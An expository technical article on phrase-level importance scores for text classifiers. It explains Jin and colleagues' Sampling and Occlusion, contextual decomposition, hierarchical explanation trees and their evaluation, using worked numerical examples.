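*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) proposes a similar solution for numerical data. When two variables are strongly correlated, marginal averages rely on combinations of values that rarely occur, where a flexible model's output is unreliable. Conditional averages of the output avoid those combinations but mix the effects of the two variables. Apley therefore averages differences in the output under conditional sampling, and compares this to paired differences in statistics. Jin and colleagues cite his work, and φ^g has the same basic form as his average.

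The parallel with Apley's method is limited. Apley changes a variable in small steps and redraws the other variables for each step, so the inputs on both sides of a difference remain plausible. Occlusion replaces the whole phrase with a placeholder in one step, using contexts that suit only the phrase. Conditional sampling therefore makes the input with the phrase realistic, but the input with the placeholder can still be out of distribution.

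For text, the case for conditional sampling is strong, because pasting a phrase into an arbitrary context usually produces an ungrammatical sentence. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that conditional methods need an additional model of how the features are related, while marginal methods run the classifier on inputs unlike its training data. Language models are good at modeling how words are related, so the need for an additional model is less of a drawback for text than for many other kinds of data.

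Marginal sampling is still useful. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) points out that users and regulators may want to know how a deployed model behaves on hypothetical cases, including unrealistic ones. Someone testing whether spammers can fool a filter by inserting "interesting" into unrelated text needs to measure the word's effect in that kind of text, which an average over normal reviews wouldn't show.

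### One sentence or general behaviour?

The main objection to context-independent importance is that it doesn't answer the question people usually ask about a prediction. Suppose someone wants to know why "The film is not interesting" scored −2.5. The averaged score for "interesting" is +1.6, which suggests that removing the word would lower the sentence's score to −4.1. Removing it would actually raise the score to −0.5, as the plain occlusion score of −2 correctly indicates.

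The objection depends on the difference between local and global explanations. A local explanation explains one prediction, whereas a global explanation describes how a model behaves over many inputs. Plain occlusion is local, while φ^g and the measures of Zien and colleagues and of Apley are global.

Jin and colleagues accept this and deliberately treat phrase importance as a global explanation problem. They then explain the individual sentence with a hierarchy that scores single words first, then longer phrases, and finally the whole sentence. In the example, "interesting" scores +1.6 and "not interesting" scores −2.5, so a reader can see that "not" reverses the word's usual effect. As the phrase grows, less context remains to sample. The whole sentence leaves none, so its score is the classifier's output for that sentence minus its output for a blank text.

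The hierarchy is useful for seeing how a sentence's score builds up from its parts, but it doesn't show what deleting "interesting" would do, because no level contains the −2. Jin and colleagues also describe a version that keeps chosen context words fixed and averages over the rest. With "not" fixed, "interesting" has a negative score again. The user must then decide which words to fix, and fixing the whole context gives plain occlusion.

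Readers who see only a word's average score would be less misled if they also saw how much the score varies across contexts. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) describes the same problem in partial dependence plots, which can show a flat line when a variable has opposite effects in equal parts of the data. Similarly, "interesting" has an average of zero at q = 0.5, even though it moves the score by two points in every context. The standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their mean, distinguishes it from a word that the classifier ignores. For "interesting", the standard deviation is 4√(q(1 − q)).

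| Word and contexts | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| "interesting", never with a negator | 2.0 | 0 |
| "interesting", negator in 10% of contexts | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| "interesting", negator in 30% of contexts | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| "interesting", negator in 50% of contexts | 0 | 2.0 |
| A word the classifier ignores | 0 | 0 |

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) likewise uses the variance of a feature's local effects to measure how strongly the feature interacts with the others. Computing the spread for Sampling and Occlusion would take almost no extra computation, because the method already calculates a separate difference for each sampled context before averaging them. More samples would make the mean more precise but wouldn't reduce this spread, which reflects how differently the classifier treats the phrase across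 contexts.

A standard deviation doesn't show that the scores of "interesting" are all either +2 or −2. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) recommends plotting a separate curve for every data point, since an average hides the individual relationships. Apley objects that such plots are more like displays of interactions, whereas a main effect is by definition a single aggregated curve. A single average is reasonable for ranking thousands of phrases, but for one word it would be easy to add the share of contexts with a negative score, and perhaps one or two of those contexts as examples. At q = 0.1, a reader would then see the average of 1.6 and also learn that the word counts against a positive review in one context out of ten, because of "not".

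## How does Sampling and Occlusion compute the average?

Context-independent importance is an average over every way of filling the positions around a phrase with words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a ten-word window can be filled in 10^40 ways, which is too many to go through. Sampling and Occlusion therefore estimates the average from a small random sample, usually 20 windows, drawn from a language model.

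### The steps

The algorithm takes a text x, a phrase p, a window size N and a number of samples K. In each round it replaces the phrase's neighbours with sampled words and computes an ordinary occlusion score in the new text.

```
SOC(x, p, N, K):
    δ = positions of the words next to p, as set by N
    total = 0
    repeat K times:
        c = words for δ, drawn from the sampler given p and the rest of x
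        a = x with c in the positions δ
        b = a with padding tokens in place of p
        total = total + s(a) − s(b)
    return total / K
```

Jin and colleagues write the same computation as

φ(p, x) = (1/|S|) Σ [ s(x_−δ ; x̂_δ) − s(x_−{δ,p} ; x̂_δ ; 0_p) ],

where the sum runs over the windows x̂_δ in the sample S, and |S| = K. The only new symbols are in the second term, where x_−{δ,p} is the text without the neighbours or the phrase, and 0_p stands for the padding tokens that replace the phrase.

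The paper's example is the word "very" in "The film is very interesting". Setting N = 1 hides one word on each side, which leaves "The film [blank] very [blank]". The table shows four rounds with made-up neighbours and scores.

| Sampled text | Score with "very" | Score without "very" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was very funny | 3.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| The film is very dull | −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
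| The film looks very good | 3.2 | 2.0 | +1.2 |
| The film is very long | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

The four differences average 0.2. If "very" raises the original sentence's score from +2 to +3, plain occlusion gives "very" a score of +1. The average is lower because "very" strengthens whatever adjective follows it, and some sampled adjectives are negative.

Each sampled word replaces exactly one original word, so sampling can't produce contexts that need extra words. In "The film is interesting", with a window of one word on each side, sampling can replace "is" with "not", but it can't replace it with the two words "is not". Near the start or end of a text, the window contains fewer words.

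### Why both texts share a context

The two texts in a pair contain the same sampled words. If those words include "superb", it raises both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes whatever "superb" contributes independently of the phrase. Only the phrase's own effect and its interactions with the sampled words remain.

As before, "interesting" changes the invented classifier's score by +2 in 90% of sampled contexts and by −2 in the 10% that contain a negator. Suppose that other words in the context also add or subtract 3 points, with equal probability and regardless of the phrase. When both texts share a context, those 3 points cancel, and the differences in score have a standard deviation of 1.2.

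If the algorithm drew a separate context for each text, the long-run average would still be 1.6, because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages. But the 3 points would no longer cancel, and the standard deviation would rise to about 4.5. The algorithm would then need about 276 pairs to match the precision of 20 pairs with shared contexts.

This calculation assumes that the sampler conditions on the phrase when it draws both contexts. If it drew the second context after the phrase was removed, the average would change, and "popcorn" could again get a positive score from a classifier that does not use that word.

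### The original sampler

Jin and colleagues use a language model built on an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much it retains from earlier words. They train it on the classifier's training texts. One half learns to predict each word from the words before it, and the other half from the words after it.

The sampler is the same size as the recurrent classifiers, which have a single layer of 128 units for film reviews, 500 for Yelp business reviews, and 300 for TACRED, a dataset for identifying relations such as a person's age or employer. The experiments use N = 10 and K = 20 as a compromise between speed and quality.

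INK Lab (2020), Jin's research group at the University of Southern California, released the sampler's code with the paper. In that code, the sampler first replaces the hidden neighbours in the window with padding tokens. The forward half then reads up to the end of the phrase, computes a probability for every possible next word, and draws one at random. It reads that word, draws another, and continues to the edge of the window. The backward half fills the left side in the same way, starting from the phrase and moving towards the beginning of the text.

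Random drawing is essential, because a sampler that always chose the most probable word would produce the same window 20 times.

Sampling in two halves keeps the sampler simple, but the definition requires words that fit all the remaining text. The forward half doesn't use the text after the window, and neither half conditions on the words the other has sampled. In "The film [blank] very [blank]", a backward half that conditions only on "very" could plausibly put "a" before it, and the forward half could add "funny". The result, "The film a very funny", makes sense near the phrase but isn't a sentence.

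One example script in the released code loads a film-review sampler whose file name includes a validation loss of 11.63, which gives a rough idea of the sampler's quality. The training program adds the losses of the two directions, so the loss in each direction is about 5.8 per word. That is a perplexity of e^5.8, or roughly 340, meaning that predicting a word is on average as uncertain as choosing among 340 equally likely words. The published results may come from a different sampler. But the figure is plausible for a small network trained on fewer than 10,000 sentences, and many of the windows it generates probably read badly.

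### What the code adds to the paper

N is probably the number of words replaced on each side of the phrase, so N = 10 would mean up to 20 replaced words. The paper defines N as the length of the context around the phrase, which sounds like a total, but its example with N = 1 replaces one word on each side, and the code draws enough words to fill N positions in each direction. In a 20-word sentence, replacing up to ten words on each side of the tenth word would replace all of its context, whereas replacing five on each side would leave nine of the surrounding words unchanged.

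The unit of N also depends on the classifier. For BERT, INK Lab train the sampler on text that BERT's tokenizer has split, so N counts tokens, and a long word can take up several positions. For Yelp and TACRED, they train the sampler on only the first 50 tokens of each text.

The program can also define the window by grammar rather than word count. It uses a parse tree, which groups the words of a sentence into nested phrases, and replaces the rest of the smallest group around the phrase. For "very" in the example, it would probably replace only "interesting".

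The formula returns one number per class, but a chart of phrase scores needs one number per phrase. For two classes, the code for a companion method in the same paper subtracts one class's number from the other's. With more classes, Jin and colleagues take the phrase's importance for the predicted class and subtract its highest importance for any other class. A phrase that raises every class's logit equally then scores zero, which avoids the weakness of logits described earlier.

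The backward half of the sampler appears to contain a mistake. It is trained to read text from right to left, but when the program prepares to sample, it feeds the text to both halves one token at a time from left to right. The backward half therefore starts from a state built in the wrong order and has read almost nothing to the right of the phrase. It reads the first word of the phrase immediately before sampling, so the first word it samples may still fit, but words further to the left are likely to fit less well. If the published experiments used this version, a corrected sampler might give better scores than those in the paper.

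### Gibbs sampling from a masked language model

Jin and colleagues mention one alternative, Gibbs sampling from a masked language model, citing Wang and Cho (2019). A masked language model uses the words on both sides of a gap, so it could avoid results like "The film a very funny".

Filling the whole window in one step wouldn't work well, because the model gives a separate set of probabilities for each hidden position, and words drawn independently may not fit together. If a gap of two words could be "New York" or "Los Angeles", drawing each word separately could produce "New Angeles".

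Gibbs sampling avoids this by changing one word at a time. It starts with any words in the window, hides one position, draws a word for it given all the other words, including those already sampled, and moves to the next position. After several passes over the window, the words should fit both each other and the fixed text. If the procedure starts from the original neighbours and stops too early, some of the original context remains, and the score still partly depends on it.

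In theory, repeated draws of this kind converge on the correct joint distribution if all the single-word probabilities come from it. A masked language model's predictions may not all come from a single joint distribution, so the result is an approximation.

Gibbs sampling is also slow. One pass over ten positions takes ten runs of the masked language model, so sampling 20 separate windows with ten passes each takes 2,000 runs per phrase. Taking all 20 windows from one continuing chain takes fewer runs, but neighbouring windows then resemble each other. If the correlation between successive differences were 0.5 and halved with each further step, 20 differences would be about as informative as seven independent ones.

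### What a newer language model would change

Given the phrase and the remaining words, a large generative model could fill both sides of the window at once, using words that fit the whole sentence. Far fewer of its texts would be ungrammatical. It would also cover more phrases than a network trained only on film reviews.

However, a language model trained on general web text might put negators near "interesting" more or less often than film reviewers do. Fine-tuning it on the classifier's training texts would reduce this problem.

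Sampling settings have a similar effect. Developers often lower a generative model's temperature to get cleaner text, which makes probable words even more probable. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. If the only options were a negator with probability 0.1 and another word with probability 0.9, the negator's probability would fall to about 0.012. The score for "interesting" would rise from 1.6 to 1.95, although neither the classifier nor the language model had changed. The released code samples from the unmodified probabilities, which is correct for estimating an average.

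Words outside the window also influence a strong model more than they influence a small LSTM, which might have lost information about the opening of a review by the time it reaches the window. A better sampler may therefore need a larger window.

### How precise is an average of 20?

Another run with different random draws would give a different score. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, the standard deviation of the differences divided by √K. For "interesting", with a standard deviation of 1.2, it is

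1.2 / √20 ≈ 0.27.

Most estimates therefore fall within about half a point of the true value of 1.6. There is a 12% chance that none of the 20 contexts contains a negator, in which case the word scores 2.0 and the sample doesn't show that its score depends on context. There is a 4% chance that five or more contain one, which lowers the score to 1.0 or less.

| Samples (K) | Standard error for "interesting" |
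|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.27 |
| 80 | 0.13 |
| 144 | 0.10 |

Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The first row matters in practice because INK Lab's instructions recommend N = 10 and K = 20, but the program defaults to N = 3 and K = 5.

For a word such as "very", whose effect can change sign, 20 samples may not be enough to tell whether the average is positive. The four differences in the table have a standard deviation of about 1.1, which would give a standard error of 0.24 at K = 20, larger than the average of 0.2.

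The example output in INK Lab's instructions gives "best" a score of 0.829247 and "best film" 0.805854, a gap of 0.023. With K = 20 independent samples, a gap that small would be distinguishable from sampling error only if the differences averaged for each phrase had a standard deviation below about 0.04. The program fixes its random seed, the number that determines its random draws, so repeating the same run should give the same scores even when they are imprecise. Changing the seed and running it again would show which digits are reliable.

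If the program reported the standard error with each score, a user could start with 20 samples and draw more only for the phrases with large errors.

### Computing cost

Each sample takes two runs of the classifier, so a phrase takes 2K = 40 runs at the usual setting. A hierarchy that joins phrases two at a time forms a binary tree, which has 20 single words and 19 longer phrases for a 20-word sentence. Scoring all 39 takes

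39 × 2 × 20 = 1,560 runs.

Plain occlusion runs the classifier 40 times, once for each phrase and once for the full text. It can reuse the full text's score for every phrase, but Sampling and Occlusion has to run the classifier again on each new context. For 2,210 sentences of 20 words, Sampling and Occlusion takes about 3.4 million runs, and plain occlusion takes about 88,000. Jin and colleagues limited the work on Yelp and TACRED by explaining a random subset of texts with at most 40 words, 500 of them for Yelp.

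Running time can differ less than the number of runs, because a graphics processor can handle many texts at once. All the texts for one phrase have the same length, so the 40 versions fit into one batch without padding. The sampler can also draw its 20 windows in parallel. A 20-word sentence then takes 39 batches of 40 texts, whereas plain occlusion needs only one. When the classifier is BERT, the small LSTM sampler probably adds little to the total running time.

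Caching, which means storing results for reuse, has limited benefit because overlapping phrases can rarely share sampled contexts. Their windows differ, and the sampler has to take a different phrase into account each time. The whole sentence has no neighbours to sample, so it needs only two runs instead of 40. When the sampler fills a short window with the same words more than once, the program can reuse the scores of the repeated texts.

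If the window covers the whole text, the score should depend almost entirely on the phrase. A user could then save more computation by scoring "interesting" once and looking up that score for every later review. With a smaller window, the stored score would not account for the original words that remain in each review.

### When the sampler writes bad text

More samples reduce random error but don't correct bias in the sampler. In the earlier example, a sampler that produced too many negators gave "interesting" a score of 1.2 instead of 1.6. With 2,000 samples, the standard error would fall to 0.04, but the score would still be about 1.2.

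Ungrammatical text causes a different problem. The classifier wasn't trained on sentences like "The film a very funny", so "very" may affect its output differently there than in a real review. Using the same context with and without "very" doesn't fix this, because removing the word can change how the classifier handles the rest of a broken sentence.

Fluent samples can still produce a misleading average if they are off-topic. A sampler trained on film reviews would surround "unpredictable" with words about plots, while one trained on car reviews might use words about steering. If the classifier being explained is for film reviews, averaging over the car-review samples would mostly measure how it responds to descriptions of cars.

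A sampler can also return windows that vary too little. If it returned the same window 20 times, the differences would all be equal and the standard error would be zero, even though the result would be plain occlusion in a single invented context. Counting the distinct windows would reveal this.

Reading a few dozen sampled texts should catch the worst failures. For common phrases, a stronger check is to compare the score with the average over real training texts that contain the phrase. If "interesting" occurs in 500 reviews, that average has a standard error of only 0.05. The sampled score needs more than the usual 20 contexts (K = 20) for this comparison, because with so few, a bias of 0.4 would be hard to distinguish from sampling error. With 400 contexts, the error falls below 0.1, and a gap of 0.4 would be clear evidence that the sampled contexts differ from the real ones.

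## How do the averaged scores show what happens when phrases combine?

Jin and colleagues developed averaged scores to build the hierarchies described earlier, trees with single words in the bottom row and the whole sentence at the top. Comparing a phrase's score with the scores of its parts should show how the classifier combines them. In one tree for a BERT classifier, "a breath of fresh air" keeps its positive score even though the classifier judges the whole review negative.

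A tree can also show where a network made a mistake. In *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) use a tree to examine a review that a recurrent network wrongly classified as positive. The tree correctly gives "a great ensemble cast" a positive score and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" a negative one. The error appears only when the two phrases are combined, which suggests that the network had learned a false interaction between them.

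### The surplus from joining two phrases

The surplus is the joint score of two neighbouring phrases minus their separate scores:

surplus = φ(both phrases as one) − φ(first phrase) − φ(second phrase).

This comparison needs non-additive scores, meaning that a phrase's score can differ from the sum of its words' scores. Scoring a phrase by adding up its words' Shapley values doesn't meet this requirement. If "interesting" scores 0 and "not" scores −2.5, the pair scores −2.5. The surplus is always zero, so the upper rows of the tree contain only sums of the scores in the bottom row.

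The separate scores must also exclude the interaction between the two phrases. Plain occlusion scores include it, so they gave +4 instead of −4 for "not interesting".

Averaging solves only part of this problem, because an averaged score still counts each interaction as often as its words accompany the phrase. With a negator in one context out of ten (q = 0.1), "interesting" scores 1.6. Neutral words often follow "not", as in "not only", so suppose that a word sampled after it is positive with probability r = 0.3, half the share assumed earlier. Its average score is then −0.5 − 4 × 0.3 = −1.7. The pair scores −2.5 if no sampled word interacts with it, so

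surplus = −2.5 − 1.6 − (−1.7) = −2.4.

The separate scores include the missing −1.6, with −0.4 in the score for "interesting" and −1.2 in the score for "not". In general, the surplus is −4(1 − q − r).

| Method | "interesting" | "not" | "not interesting" | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain occlusion | −2 | −4.5 | −2.5 | +4 |
| Summed Shapley values | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Averaged over contexts (q = 0.1, r = 0.3) | 1.6 | −1.7 | −2.5 | −2.4 |
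| Each phrase alone | 2 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −4 |

Plain occlusion corresponds to q = r = 1, because the other word is always there, and scoring each phrase alone corresponds to q = r = 0. Averaging therefore works best for phrases that seldom occur together and does little for fixed expressions such as "hocus pocus". Since "hocus" almost always comes before "pocus", a good sampler would usually put the missing word back, and the surplus would be nearly the same as with plain occlusion, with the same wrong sign.

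The surplus also depends on the sampler. If r were 0.6, the surplus would be −1.2, and a reader might conclude that the classifier negates half as strongly. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) treats this influence as a choice and offers three versions of the same decomposition, which give increasing weight to the distribution of the features. The −4 comes from comparing words with blanks, and only the −2.4 also reflects how common the words are.

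Two phrases can have a surplus even if they don't interact. In the earlier example, "charming" scored 1.28 because 40% of its sampled contexts contained "funny", which makes "charming" partly redundant. Suppose the classifier ignores "village", and only 10% of the sampled contexts for "charming village" contain "funny". The longer phrase then scores 2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 1.82. The surplus of 0.54 comes entirely from the change in sampled contexts.

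The surplus also has a larger sampling error than the individual scores, because it combines several estimates. At 20 contexts per phrase, the standard error is 0.27 for "interesting" and 0.41 for "not", which gives about 0.49 for the surplus. With an error of that size, we can conclude that the surplus of −2.4 is negative, but a surplus of −0.5 could easily be noise.

Someone who wants only the interaction can skip the averaging and apply the earlier interaction formula to the original sentence. This takes four runs of the classifier and gives −4 for "not interesting". The result always equals the plain occlusion surplus with its sign reversed, so plain occlusion already captures the interaction, but it doesn't give a score for "interesting" that describes the word's usual effect. Averaging provides that score but distorts the surplus. A tree could show both, with averaged scores for the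 phrases and the four-run result at each join.

### Splitting the network's calculation

Contextual decomposition is meant to isolate a phrase's contribution inside the network without changing the text. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) developed it for LSTMs and illustrates the need for it with "used to be my favorite", a negative phrase that contains a strongly positive word. The earlier methods it tested scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

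The method divides every hidden state h, the vector that the network passes from one step to the next, into two parts:

h = β + γ.

The part β comes only from the phrase, and γ includes everything that involves other words. The method carries this split through each operation of the network up to the last state. Multiplying the final β by the classifier's output weights gives the phrase's score. The scores from β and γ add up to the classifier score, apart from any constant in the output layer.

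LSTMs multiply vectors element by element, which mixes the contributions of the phrase and its context. Suppose one factor is 2 from the phrase plus 1 from the context, and the other is 0.5 from the phrase plus −3 from the context. The product is 3 × (−2.5) = −7.5. Only 2 × 0.5 = 1 comes from the phrase alone, so 1 goes to β and the remaining −8.5, which includes both products of phrase and context, goes to γ. Products of the phrase with a bias, a learned constant that is the same for every text, also go to β.

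Non-linear functions have no such separate terms. For a function σ, and with the bias left out, Murdoch and colleagues average the phrase's effect with the context present and with it absent:

β′ = ½[σ(β + γ) − σ(γ)] + ½[σ(β) − σ(0)].

This is a Shapley value for two players, the phrase and its context. The first half contains γ, so the result depends on the sentence. For example, take ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and let β = 2. If γ = 0, the phrase's score is 2. If γ = −3, the score is only 1, because β + γ = −1 and γ = −3 both become zero, so the first half contributes nothing.

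Murdoch and colleagues used these scores to measure negation. They searched the Stanford Sentiment Treebank for short phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". They then subtracted the scores of the negator and of the words it negates from the score of each whole phrase. The results clearly separated negations that made a phrase positive from those that made it negative. With plain occlusion, the two groups overlapped noticeably around zero.

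The separation suggests that the scores capture something real about negation, even though the division is only approximate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that the method can misallocate credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words. The parts always add up to the right total, so checking their sum wouldn't reveal such an error.

Singh and colleagues extended the method to other networks and changed the rule for ReLU to β′ = ReLU(β), because the original rules performed poorly on deep image networks. The new rule doesn't use γ at all. But context returns through the bias b, which Singh and colleagues divide in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two parts:

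β′ = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|),

where W is a layer's weight matrix. If Wβ = 2 and b = −1, the phrase carries the whole bias when the context contributes nothing, and gets 1. When the context contributes 3 or −3, the phrase carries two fifths of the bias and gets 1.6. Jin and colleagues identify γ in both sets of rules as the reason why neither method meets their requirement of context independence.

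### Averaging inside the network

Jin and colleagues' remedy, Sampling and Contextual Decomposition, applies the averaged difference at each non-linear function instead of only at the classifier's output:

β′ = E[σ(β + γ) − σ(γ)].

The method averages over values of γ from sampled contexts. To obtain them, it runs the network on each sampled text and records the input h to every non-linear function. During the decomposition, it computes σ(h) − σ(h − β) for each recorded input and averages the results. Subtracting β from h removes the phrase's part of the input, so this step needs no placeholder.

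The table applies the calculation to a ReLU with β = 2 and four invented contexts.

| Context's part γ | Output with phrase | Output without phrase | Difference | Original contextual decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| +1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The differences average 1.25, and the phrase gets this value whichever of the four contexts it came from. The rest gets the function's output minus 1.25. If the original context was −3, the output is 0, so the rest gets −1.25.

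Jin and colleagues treat multiplication in the same way. The original method removes every product of phrase and context from the phrase's part, while the sampling version keeps the average of those products. A word like "not" therefore keeps some of its negating effect, as it does in Sampling and Occlusion. For the same reason, the surplus should be too small.

The decomposition requires access to the network's internal values and a rule for every kind of layer. Transformers, for example, repeatedly rescale their vectors by a factor that depends on all the vector's elements. For short phrases, Jin and colleagues don't split this factor between the phrase and its context, because they assume the phrase hardly affects it. Sampling and Occlusion requires no such rules, and it matched or beat the decomposition in most of their comparisons, so it is the easier choice for scoring phrases.

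Unlike occluding the input, decomposition can show how parts of the network affect each other. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) adapts decomposition to find circuits, small sets of components that carry out a specific task, such as deciding which of two numbers is greater.

### Building the tree

A tree needs a rule for choosing which phrases to score. For film reviews, Jin and colleagues use the parse trees that come with the dataset. For other texts, a parser can supply the groups, as in *GrammarSHAP* by Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues (2022). This method treats each grammatical group as a single feature and computes new Shapley values at every level. In the paper's examples, it found both positive and negative phrases in mixed reviews, whereas summing single-word values missed phrases that opposed the overall prediction. The comparison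 is informal, but it illustrates the benefit of non-additive phrase scores.

A parser groups words by grammar, but the classifier may combine them differently. Singh and colleagues instead build the tree from the scores. Their method, agglomerative contextual decomposition, starts with single words and selects those with the highest scores. It then tries to extend each selected phrase by one adjacent word and ranks the extensions by how much they raise the score. It repeats these steps until it has selected every word.

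Jin and colleagues use the same procedure with their own scores. Suppose the tree explains why "The film is not interesting" is negative, so all the signs are reversed. "Not" scores 1.7, "interesting" scores −1.6 and the other words score 0. "Not" enters the tree first. Extending it to "is not" adds nothing, while extending it to "not interesting" raises the score by 0.8 to 2.5. This is the largest gain available, so "not interesting" comes next.

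The gain of 0.8 is smaller than the surplus, which is 2.4 with the signs reversed, because the ranking doesn't subtract the added word's own score. A phrase can therefore grow because the next word is important by itself, even if that word doesn't interact with the phrase. Since the order in which words enter this kind of tree is weak evidence of interaction, a reader should compare the scores at each join.

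*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) describes a method called HEDGE that works in the opposite direction. It starts with the whole sentence and repeatedly splits a phrase where the interaction between its two sides is weakest. It measures that interaction by averaging the four-run calculation over versions of the text with neighbouring phrases present or absent. For the negative fragment "a waste of good performance", the most important phrase in the resulting tree is "waste of good", so a reader can see that "waste" outweighs "good".

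At least in its published formula, HEDGE chooses the split with the lowest signed interaction, so a strongly negative interaction counts as weak. In a positive review, "funny" and "charming" have an interaction of −1.8 because they are redundant, so the formula would separate them before two words that don't interact at all. Using the absolute value would avoid this.

### Extracting rules from a classifier

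Clustering can also find phrases that work like classification rules. Jin and colleagues tried this on a sentence from TACRED, the relation dataset, that an LSTM classified as describing siblings. They built a tree for the sentence and kept the phrases whose scores exceeded a threshold. The result was "a sister, O-Person", where "O-Person" is a placeholder for one of the two people in the relation. Contextual decomposition did not find this pattern in the same sentence.

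Averaged scores are useful for finding a classifier's rules because a rule should hold in more than one sentence. A phrase that scores highly across 20 sampled contexts is more likely to affect new sentences than one that scores highly only in its original context. Examples of these patterns include "a [NUMBER] man" for a person's age and "neither funny nor provocative" for a negative review. The classifier also treats "chief engineer of the [ORGANIZATION]" as evidence that someone is a top member of the organisation, though many chief engineers may not be. A developer could use such a pattern to spot a rule that the classifier shouldn't rely on.

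These are selected examples, so they don't establish how reliable the extracted rules are. A stricter test would be to collect new sentences containing "a sister, O-Person" and count how often the classifier predicts siblings. The test should include sentences such as "she never had a sister, O-Person said", which contain the phrase but don't express the sibling relation.

### Must the words be adjacent?

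The trees described so far join only neighbouring words. In *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this restriction the connecting rule and argue that it hides important interactions. Transformers relate all the words of a text to each other in parallel, so two words can interact strongly at any distance. Some tasks also require connections between distant words. For example, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a classifier may need to match "has a" in one with "available" in the other.

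The problem also occurs in sentiment analysis. In the sentence "the band's courage in the face of official repression is inspiring", for example, the important combination is "courage" with "is inspiring". The shortest unbroken phrase containing both has nine words, including "repression". A tree of adjacent phrases can show their interaction only in the score for that whole phrase, mixed with the effects of the words in between.

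Ju and colleagues drop the restriction and repeatedly merge the two groups of words that interact most strongly, wherever they are. To measure the interaction between groups g and k, they test how much removing one changes the score A of the other:

interaction strength = |A(g) − A(g without k)| + |A(k) − A(k without g)|.

With plain occlusion, "interesting" scores −2 beside "not" and +2 without it, a change of 4. "Not" scores −4.5 beside "interesting" and −0.5 without it, also a change of 4. The strength is the sum of the absolute values of these changes, so it is 8, twice the size of the true interaction. The two changes are always equal with occlusion, as Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, an earlier version of the paper. Because the absolute values discard the sign, the strength can be used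 to identify which words to merge but not whether they reverse or reinforce each other.

To test the trees, Ju and colleagues removed the 10% or 20% of words that each explanation ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On film reviews and sentence pairs, the average fall was 63.6 percentage points for their occlusion-based trees and 52.5 for occlusion without a tree. They acknowledge that this test favours methods based on removing words. Trees limited to adjacent words also did worse than unrestricted ones on both datasets, and the bias cannot easily explain this difference because both versions used occlusion. The connecting rule therefore seems to make the trees worse, at least for explaining individual predictions.

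Unrestricted groups are harder to read because they no longer form a tree of unbroken phrases. Ju and colleagues display only the newly merged group at each step. Their method also has to compare many more pairs, and *PE* (2024), which proposes a faster way to build such hierarchies, criticises it as slow. A 20-word sentence requires 190 comparisons at the start and 171 more after merges. At three classifier runs per comparison, the total is 1,083 runs, and storing repeated results saves about half.

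Ju and colleagues' method can use other scores in place of occlusion, but combining it directly with sampling would take many model runs. Measuring all 361 interactions in 20 sampled contexts, with four versions of each text, would take 28,880 runs. It would take fewer to choose the groups with plain occlusion and compute averaged scores only for the 39 groups in the finished hierarchy, which adds at most 1,560 runs. For a group such as "courage … is inspiring", the sampler would have to replace words around both parts, including those between them.

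## Do averaged scores describe a classifier better than plain occlusion?

In 2020, Jin and colleagues compared averaged scores with plain occlusion on three datasets and two kinds of classifier. The averaged scores agreed better with reference scores in every case, by a large margin for BERT on reviews and by less elsewhere. However, the reference scores hardly depend on context, so part of the advantage may come from the choice of measure.

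### The 2020 experiments

For each dataset, Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM and fine-tuned BERT. The datasets were Yelp reviews, the relation dataset TACRED, and SST-2, a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with only positive and negative labels. BERT classified 92% of the film reviews and 96% of the Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 82% and 95% for the LSTM. On TACRED, BERT had an F1 score of 0.68 and the LSTM 0.64. (The F1 score combines the share of predicted relations that are correct with the share of actual relations that the classifier finds. Its maximum is 1.)

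One measure is the Pearson correlation between the importance scores of words and their weights in a bag-of-words model. This model is a linear classifier that ignores word order, gives each word a single weight, and adds up the weights of the words in a text. The reasoning is that if the linear model is accurate, its weights show how important each word generally is. The correlation is 1 when the scores and weights lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Murdoch and colleagues had used the same test for contextual decomposition.

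The other measure compares phrase scores with the treebank's human ratings of how positive or negative each phrase in its parse trees is. The classifiers were trained only on whole sentences, without these phrase ratings. Yelp and TACRED have no such ratings, so only the word measure applies to them.

The table shows the correlations for Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) and four alternatives. "Phrase alone" is Direct Feed, and "corpus average" uses real training texts instead of sampled contexts. GradSHAP combines Integrated Gradients with ideas from Shapley values.

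| Dataset, classifier and measure | Plain occlusion | Phrase alone | GradSHAP | Corpus average | SOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT, words | 0.223 | 0.201 | 0.507 | 0.522 | 0.627 |
| SST-2, BERT, phrases | 0.408 | 0.489 | 0.599 | 0.474 | 0.663 |
| SST-2, LSTM, words | 0.649 | 0.680 | 0.702 | 0.727 | 0.723 |
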